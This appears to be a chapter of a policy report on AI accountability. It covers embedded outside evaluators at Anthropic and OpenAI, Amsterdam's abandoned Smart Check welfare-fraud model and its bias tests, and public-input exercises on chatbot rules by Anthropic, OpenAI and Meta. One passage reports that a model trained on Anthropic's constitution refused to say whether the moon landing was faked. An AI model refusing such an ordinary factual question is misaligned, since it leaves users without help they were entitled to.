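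Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help rivals do the same. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

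METR has no power to make Anthropic slow down or correct its August report. The assessment's effect so far has come through publicity. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that improves itself, and that some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation.

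### Can the evaluators stay independent?

SE Gyges's essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* raises two doubts: the two organisations have social ties, and Anthropic can withdraw the access METR's work depends on.

On the first point, METR can cite its record. It rejected the evidence in Anthropic's February report, and in November it found that the company might have missed its own warning sign. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it has other funding. But in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. That judgment may have been correct, but it leaves open how METR would behave if it thought a model too dangerous to use. So far, the reviews show that it is willing to criticise Anthropic's reasoning.

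The second doubt is harder to answer, because money can't replace access. Only Anthropic can end that access, and an evaluator it sent away could still publish an opinion but would be back to testing finished models from outside. Anthropic would get bad publicity, especially after Amodei's public pledge, so the evaluator has some leverage too.

Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. The randomised trial of centrally paid environmental auditors supports Anthropic's preference and is a reason to treat Accenture's findings with more caution than METR's. But pooled funding would not remove Accenture's interest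 in staying on good terms with Anthropic as a supplier.

### OpenAI's promise and its terms

The critics NPR interviewed compared OpenAI's pilots with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because staff "tell you what you're missing". None of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, where an ordinary employee would learn much of what was going on.

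Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, replied that the assessors could work closely with "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally.

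OpenAI can fairly cite the lack of standards if accused of breaking an industry rule, but that doesn't explain why the pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing capable assessors when nobody had forced it to, but notes that the company presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The accord asks only for outside auditors or evaluators, so a company can comply while giving them much less access than its employees have.

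Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Broader and deeper access may close some of the gap, but they have not finalised the details.

### Access is not evidence

Even very good access doesn't guarantee a reliable finding, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. For example, the staff investigating the Hugging Face incident worked inside OpenAI with a large body of transcripts, but they had six days and unreliable AI helpers. Similarly, METR got the results of Anthropic's survey, but they provided little information about the overall risk.

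According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Embedded evaluations are particularly hard to repeat. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's analysis because the data are confidential, and a second team inside the company might find that the models and systems had changed. Gender Shades was easier to repeat, since anyone with its portraits could run them through a commercial service and compare the results.

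One partial answer is to embed several evaluators who can check and contradict each other. OpenAI has four assessors, but they work on largely different subjects, so they mostly can't corroborate each other's findings.

### Proposals for stronger terms

The AI Evaluator Forum published its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* on the day that Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. More than 100 people have signed this open letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

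1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. A developer should not own them, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them make their disagreements known.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak freely to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
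4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. This includes protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after a bad report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Accenture is a major customer of the company it evaluates, which is hard to reconcile with the first condition. Transluce may not report results for internal-only models, which conflicts with the third condition unless every such result would endanger one of the protected interests. OpenAI's list of approved employees conflicts with the fifth condition. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the fifth, but the conditions still allow heavy redaction because intellectual property is one of the interests a developer may protect.

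Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, since models, permissions and monitoring systems change all the time. At a minimum, they say, evaluators should examine how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are trying to do what their developers intend. A developer that refuses a request for information should give a specific reason. Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every three months and say whether redactions affected the conclusions.

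They also try to ensure that somebody responds to a bad finding. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's reply, and serious concerns would go to the board or a similar body. The developer would publish the recommendations it accepted and report on its progress. If these steps failed, the most serious concerns should eventually go to a government body. This last proposal would do the most to turn embedded assessment into accountability in Bovens's sense, because a government, unlike an evaluator, can have the power to penalise a company.

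Charnock and colleagues suggest that a contract could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish, to reassure developers who worry about legal or reputational harm. This works against their other suggestions, because a company would be most tempted to withdraw after a damaging finding. But the worry is reasonable, since while assessments remain voluntary, a developer that admits outside evaluators takes on risks that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues fear that this will discourage companies from taking part. A legal duty on all large developers, such as Illinois's annual audits, is the more direct solution.

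Another problem is that readers learn little from the word "audit" about how much checking took place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, addresses this by proposing four AI Assurance Levels, which range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. Both companies speak of "embedded" evaluators, but the levels would help readers distinguish Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI from METR's continuing presence at Anthropic. Unlike the highest level, the current arrangements depend heavily on companies being honest about what they show.

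Stronger terms for outside evaluators would still not settle who decides how much risk is acceptable. METR, for example, judged Anthropic's models against Anthropic's own early warning threshold. One proposal would pair embedded evaluators with a citizens' assembly.

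## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: tools, public objection and outside investigation

Amsterdam's city government consulted some of the people who would bear the risk before trying out Smart Check, a machine learning model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates told the city to abandon it. The city changed the model, tried it on real applicants in 2023, and dropped it that November. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), based on an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

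### What the model did

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, which may delay payments.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to carry out fewer investigations and have a larger share of them uncover a real problem, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. The model could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

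The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type that lets staff see how much each piece of information adds to a person's score. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

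Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, warned that such records carry over old prejudices. If caseworkers had wrongly found fault with one ethnic group more often, the model would learn to suspect that group. The records were also unrepresentative. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that over half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective.

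### The city's precautions

A national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam therefore took far more care than most. It assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and planned to train staff not to trust the model's output too readily. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Data scientists had their own manual, the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which describes structural bias as "a social issue first and a technical issue second" and covers much the same ground as the fairness toolkits that companies use.

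The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a task. Caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women more often than men. These results let the city judge whether the model's bias was worse than that of the people it would replace.

### Which errors should be equal?

The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so no group should face them more often than another. The table applies the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model to 1,000 people in each group.

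| | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of people with no problem who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the city's measure, the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, because it wrongly flagged 177 of them for every 137 Dutch applicants. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, which made the model unfair to the Dutch by another measure, the false discovery rate. The city considered this measure and rejected it as too concerned with the model's efficiency. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions made much the same comparison for its benefits model.

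Reducing one gap can widen the other. If the city had cut the wrong flags on non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 and kept all 354 correct ones, the groups would have been equal by the city's measure. But 28 per cent of flags on non-Dutch applicants would then have been wrong, compared with 40 per cent for Dutch applicants, widening the gap between those shares from 6 percentage points to 12.

The city could close that gap too by giving up correct flags on non-Dutch applicants until only 209 remained. But the model would then catch 35 per cent of the problem cases among non-Dutch applicants and 44 per cent among Dutch applicants, because the percentages imply that about 597 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had a problem worth investigating, compared with 470 of the Dutch. As long as a model wrongly flags some people and the groups differ in how many real problems they have, it can't make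 all three measures equal. Someone has to choose between them, and in Amsterdam the city made that choice.

None of these measures can detect bias in the investigators' judgments. If investigators searched harder for faults in one group's applications and so found more of them, the model's flags on that group would look more accurate than they were.

### The correction and the live pilot

The city first tested the model in May 2022, on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality.

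The data scientists responded by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count more than others. They gave less weight to non-Western nationals whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not. For Western nationals they did the reverse. Nationality was still not an input to the model, but the model learned a weaker link between problem applications and the traits that tend to go with a non-Western nationality.

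On the test data, the correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western nationals, and the city's tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in a pilot where, unlike in the tests, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
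|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, test data | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In the pilot, the bias had reversed. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs.

The surplus of flags is easier to explain than the reversed bias. More than half of the cases in the model's training records deserved investigation, so the model greatly overestimated how often ordinary applications would have problems. A threshold higher than 0.56 would have reduced the number of flags, but it would not necessarily have removed the bias, and Lighthouse Reports could not establish what caused the bias.

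One possible cause is that reweighting fits a correction to one set of people. If the link between, say, the number of registered addresses and nationality is weaker among new applicants, a correction of the same size will overshoot and favour the group it was meant to protect. Chance may also have contributed, because few wrong flags are left to compare once 1,600 applications are divided by sex or nationality.

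The Municipality of Amsterdam describes the pilot more favourably than the journalists do. It says that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", that there were fewer wrong flags, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The municipality gives no figures, while the journalists published theirs, so their account is more credible on the number of flags. The two accounts of bias are closer than they look, because a sample can show a gap and still be too small to prove that the model discriminates.

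### What the Participation Council objected to

The Participation Council, which had up to 15 members, advised the city on welfare and work. At least a third of the seats were for benefit recipients, and the rest were for organisations that represented them, including trade unions. The members had a direct stake in the system, unlike those of a citizens' assembly, who are a random sample of the public.

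Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015) set up the council. The city's executive appointed the members, normally from the council's own nominations, and paid for its work. The council could give advice with or without a request. The executive had to weigh that advice but did not have to follow it, and the ordinance did not require reasons for rejecting it.

City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, while the model was still in development. They explained its purpose, its data and their analysis of bias. Two more meetings followed. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s.

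In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, writing that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It had three main objections:

- The model then used applicants' year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud.
- Only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's personal data to find them was disproportionate.
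- The city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

The team removed age and some other variables and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it did not stop. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. "There was too much emotion in that group," he said, and its members feared another scandal.

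De Koning may have been right that no version of the model would have satisfied the council. But the council gave reasons for its objection about proportionality, which did not depend on how the model treated different groups. The council reached its view two months before the city's first test found heavy bias. The city treated the advice as a list of faults to fix, which dealt with the first objection and left the other two largely unanswered.

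The elected city council had even less influence at that stage. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked to decide.

### Why the city stopped

Another critic, Hans de Zwart, had been advising the city. De Zwart, a digital rights campaigner and researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, warned officials that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such biases would be hard to detect. In early November 2023 he recommended ending the project, arguing that it would always risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify that risk.

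Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The city said it did so because it could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. Groot Wassink said afterwards that he would have found it very hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him for it. The city council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

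The bias test on live data did the most to end Smart Check, because it gave the alderman a result he couldn't defend. De Zwart's advice, which came at about the same time, supported the same decision. Deloitte and the city's privacy bodies had cleared the project before the pilot. The municipality credits the Participation Council's concerns with "ultimately leading to" the end of Smart Check, through city councillors who shared them. That gives its own process too much credit, since the decision came 20 months after the advice and followed a live trial. The Participation Council's clearest effect was on the list of variables.

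That autumn, the Rekenkamer, the city's outside auditor, had advised the executive to decide for itself whether algorithms were fair, and to discuss with the city council how certain it should be that they were free of bias. The executive accepted this advice on 10 October in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), while rejecting a general ban on algorithms. The letter doesn't mention Smart Check, but within two months Groot Wassink had made such a decision about it.

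The Participation Council ended soon after the model did. The executive proposed abolishing it on 12 December 2023, and the city council agreed in January. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the abolition to an evaluation that found the system was not working properly. The decision does not connect the abolition to Smart Check. The rules for a successor body (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) bar former Participation Council members from joining.

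### What access let the journalists establish

In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports filed a public records request for Smart Check's code and documents. It had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere, but Amsterdam handed everything over at once. According to Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city was confident at the time that it had built a fair system.

European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group. The results covered the training data, the first test and the live pilot, with and without the reweighting. An outsider with only black-box access could not have traced the bias through those stages.

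The journalists confirmed the bias the city had found and discovered another it had missed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag parents than people without children, and reweighting by nationality had widened that gap. The city later said that its analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Its staff had tested only the groups they thought of, and outside evaluation can correct that kind of omission.

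The journalists had to trust the city not to send false numbers. They saw no sign that it had, and the results broadly matched the city's internal reports. More worryingly, the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The main findings held, but the city's records were not good enough for an exact check.

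Lighthouse Reports chose its own target and questions and published its method, code and data, so it had more freedom than the evaluators inside OpenAI have. But the city had volunteered to run the remote tests and could have declined. The investigation came out in June 2025, more than a year and a half after the pilot ended, so its publication did not affect the decision to stop.

### Did the safeguards work?

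There is a good case that they did. The city had said in advance what it would measure, limited the trial to a few months, looked for bias in the results and stopped when it found some. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

The safeguards produced a warning but did not determine what the city would do. De Koning and others on the team saw the results and wanted to keep testing and refining the model for perhaps another 12 months. An elected official overruled them, partly because he expected to answer for the outcome in the council chamber. In Bovens's terms, the city council was a forum that could impose consequences, and the prospect of facing it helped turn the test results into a decision. A company with no such forum might have responded to the same figures with another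 round of reweighting.

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say of the model that "this is not discriminating". The city could not say that of its caseworkers either, since its own test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals, yet the decision returned the work to them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". As of June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination by caseworkers, she said the council had always maintained that it existed.

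### The question the tests left open

The Participation Council objected to processing every applicant's data to catch a few, and would have done so even if the pilot had found equal error rates. De Zwart similarly said the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

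Dutch law allows this kind of objection. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the country's human rights institute, explains that when a rule looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, courts treat it as lawful only if its aim is legitimate and the means are suitable and necessary. The means are necessary only if they are proportionate to the harm and there is no less intrusive method available. A fairness measure can help show that a group is at a disadvantage, but not that the city needed to profile applicants at all. Weerts concludes that such measures are never enough on their own to detect or prevent discrimination.

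The question of purpose still depends partly on evidence. If the model had halved the number of needless investigations, it would have been easier to call proportionate, and blocking it would have harmed the honest applicants it spared. The pilot found no such benefit, which weakened the city's case. But even after a successful trial, someone would have had to decide whether the benefit justified the intrusion. The Participation Council could only advise on that, and the elected council did not vote on the project until it was over.

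The issue has since reached national politics. In May 2026 a subcommittee of the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism called on the government to halt its current data-driven profiling. Its co-chair, Ghebreab, told his university in an interview that nobody has convincingly shown that profiling works (UvA, *Risk profiling by the government*, 2026). The commission wants profiling to be used in future only if it is proven to be effective and not to discriminate.

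It suggests random checks as one alternative, and Ghebreab says research has found them at least as effective. They would be fairer in one sense, because everyone would have the same chance of being checked. But if the Participation Council was right that about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 people checked at random would have committed no fraud.

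## Companies that asked the public: Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Amsterdam's Participation Council gave its opinion on a model the city was already building. Some AI companies have asked the public the more general question of how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic trained an experimental model on rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. OpenAI asked people in 19 countries which answers they preferred, and compared the results with its own published rules. Meta has held a series of online discussions with Stanford University. These exercises, unlike an audit, let members of the public help choose the standard.

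### How Anthropic collected rules from the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method guided by a written list of principles, the "constitution". The company's developers chose the original principles, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, tested a constitution written by the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

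A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not match the sample on race because they could use only the categories that the survey company tracked. They also excluded the people least familiar with generative AI, those who had never read about it or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

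Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. Each person had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before adding a statement. The researchers supplied 21 statements of their own as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

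The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant to a constitution, which left 275 statements. They deleted "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a model can't report anything merely because its constitution tells it to. That was a sensible technical decision, but it also shows that participants could propose rules only for the chatbot, not for the company.

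### The group-aware consensus score

A simple vote would let a large group outvote a small one every time. To avoid this, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software first placed participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and then divided the map into clusters. It found two groups, the larger with about two thirds of the participants. For each statement, the software estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the results:

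score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

If 60 per cent of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If 80 per cent of the larger group but only 30 per cent of the smaller agrees with a second statement, it scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the larger group has two thirds of the voters, the second statement would win a simple poll, with about 63 per cent support against 60. The group-aware score ranks it lower because most of the smaller group doesn't support it.

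Neither statement would have come close to entering the public's constitution. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. A statement that both groups supported equally needed agreement from about 85 per cent of each to be included. The researchers wanted documents of similar size so that the training would work and the comparison would be fair, which are good reasons for an experiment but have nothing to do with how much agreement a rule should need.

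*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that the process still involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The score partly addresses this objection, because a group that votes differently on many subjects can keep a statement's score low even if the group is much smaller than the other. But the score protects only people who form such a group. Blind people, for instance, may disagree with one another about most things and be spread across both groups, so their shared objection to a statement would hardly affect its score.

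### From votes to a trained model

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In this kind of training, an AI system picks whichever of two responses better fits a principle, and the model learns to produce responses like those picked.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it tended to describe what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

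| | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test (MMLU), correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths test (GSM8K), correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, score from human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, score from human raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The two models were about equally capable. Their scores from raters differed by 22 points on the Elo system used in chess, where a lead of that size means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the gap only just significant. It seems to favour Anthropic's constitution, although they label the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

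The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it is asked about people without enough information to answer. The model with the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. But the documents also differed in form, which weakens this result as evidence for public participation. For example, the team had removed repetition from the public's version, while Anthropic's used the word "harmless" six times. The lower bias may have come from the way the principles were written, which a company could copy without consulting the public.

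The experiment also couldn't establish whether the model followed the public's principles, because the researchers had only examples and no direct measure. In one example, the public's model explained the scientific consensus when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model refused to answer. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution.

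### Voting without discussion

Polis let participants read one another's statements, but they could not question an expert, reply to an objection or ask a statement's author to defend it. The process therefore involved very little public deliberation, as the term is defined for citizens' assemblies. Huang and colleagues accept that discussion between participants might have produced "a more reflective public voice".

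Discussion might also have exposed conflicts between principles. Under the public's constitution, answers should be clear and concise but also reflect all sides of a question. Participants voted on each statement separately, so nobody decided which should take priority, and the researchers left such choices to the model.

The researchers were encouraged by how much people agreed, and suggested that public input could "transcend partisan divides". But it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful. The researchers also point out that people who vote for that principle may still disagree about what a respectful answer to a particular question would be.

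### OpenAI's survey of preferred answers

OpenAI, by contrast, asked people about particular answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person looked at between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants had to be able to read English, but they did not need to read the Model Spec, the public document that contains OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

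OpenAI then had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and OpenAI concluded that people "largely agree with the Spec". If the figure counts pairs of answers, a common way to compare rankings, random rankings would agree half the time, so 80 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it applied the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text of the Model Spec.

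The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI systems turned them into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, deferred some to later work, and set some aside "based on principle or feasibility". LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content, among others.

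OpenAI gave several reasons for not simply following participants' preferences. A participant who judges one answer has no reason to think about what would happen if millions of people could request something similar. OpenAI worried that permissive rules could allow mass political manipulation. Participants could also judge erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. Some rules would require the model to infer a user's intentions, which it might not do reliably.

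These weaknesses come from how OpenAI designed the survey. OpenAI could have told participants about mass manipulation and let them reconsider their rankings, as a citizens' assembly would. It also didn't ask them whether the final proposals reflected their views. OpenAI says that more consequential changes need "more deliberation and expert input".

The Model Spec arranges instructions in a hierarchy, and OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes at higher levels, especially to rules for the whole platform. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules with the most authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* nevertheless presents collective alignment as a way "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, which is a large claim for a survey whose results OpenAI can refuse.

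### Meta's community forums

Meta's forums involve much more discussion. Meta runs them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab as deliberative polls, which survey participants before and after the discussions. The first forum on chatbots took place over a weekend in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the results.

The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, countries that Meta had selected. About a third were interested in joining the discussions, and 1,545 did. They read briefing materials that an advisory committee had checked, met in small groups by video, and put questions to experts. Software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet members to talk. A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without joining any discussion, so the researchers could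 account for changes of opinion that would have happened anyway.

The biggest shift in opinion in Brazil and the United States was against letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. On a ten-point scale, support fell by 1.1 points more among Brazilian participants than in the control group, and by 0.6 points more among Americans. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, discussion increased support for using past conversations if people knew about it and could delete their history.

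Most opinions moved much less. The report compares participants with the control group on 36 proposals in each of the four countries, and 30 of the 144 comparisons show a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about seven. Chang and colleagues reasonably argue that it is also worth knowing which opinions survive a weekend of counterarguments.

They also say that the results apply to each country's general population, which is too strong. Only 9 per cent of the people YouGov interviewed took part, and weighting can't fully correct for an unusual interest in AI. The control group isn't a perfect comparison either, because 74 per cent of its members finished the study, compared with 39 per cent of those invited to the discussions. Even before the discussions, participants in Germany were much less willing than the control group to let informed users have romantic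 relationships with chatbots.

### What Meta did with the results

Meta's clearest example of a product change comes from an earlier forum on bullying in its virtual worlds. Meta says the forum "played a direct role" in the introduction of mute assist, a tool that uses automatic speech detection in public virtual spaces.

Meta's claims about its 2023 chatbot forum are vaguer. According to *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the results guided notices that tell users about AI activity, informed Meta's approach to chatbot memory, and helped a team choose a more neutral default style for AI agents. Each fits what participants said. But Meta might have done the same without a forum, and it has not published the internal decisions that would show whether the forum made a difference.

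That page doesn't mention one of the forum's firmest results. After the discussions, between 73 and 78 per cent of participants in each country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, with no romantic relationships. In August 2025, Reuters reported from a leaked document that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed the passages. The forum's proposals about romance had not singled out children, so the guidelines did not contradict a specific answer. But the participants could not have objected to the guidelines, because they had no access to them.

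Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab, responded to the reports about Meta's guidelines in an opinion piece, *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025). She argues that deliberation can raise questions that a company's own teams miss, but that "voluntary experiments aren't enough". She wants policymakers to create institutions that encourage companies to consult the public. Her lab would probably benefit from more such work, but she was also criticising the limits of a programme that the lab helps to run.

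Meta held a second chatbot forum in October 2024, with 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) also reports a control group of 1,033. Participants wanted AI agents to remember earlier conversations if users had control, and preferred agents adapted to their culture. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* calls these findings "a helpful perspective" but names no product that changed because of them.

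The programme itself did change. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* announced that Meta would publish more about how it used the results and would support independent researchers who wanted to study the data. The lab would also hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them how Meta had responded. With these calls, the forums come closer to accountability than the surveys do, because the lab explains Meta's conduct to the people Meta consulted, though participants still can't impose any consequence if the explanation is poor.

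### The industry-wide forum

In November 2025, Meta joined Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal in a forum on AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as booking or buying things for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from India and the United States took part. Outside groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials for balance. The lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the subjects as "complex questions the AI industry is considering", so the agenda still reflected the companies' interests.

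Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. Stanford's announcement gives no figures for these opinions or for how much they changed, and doesn't mention a control group.

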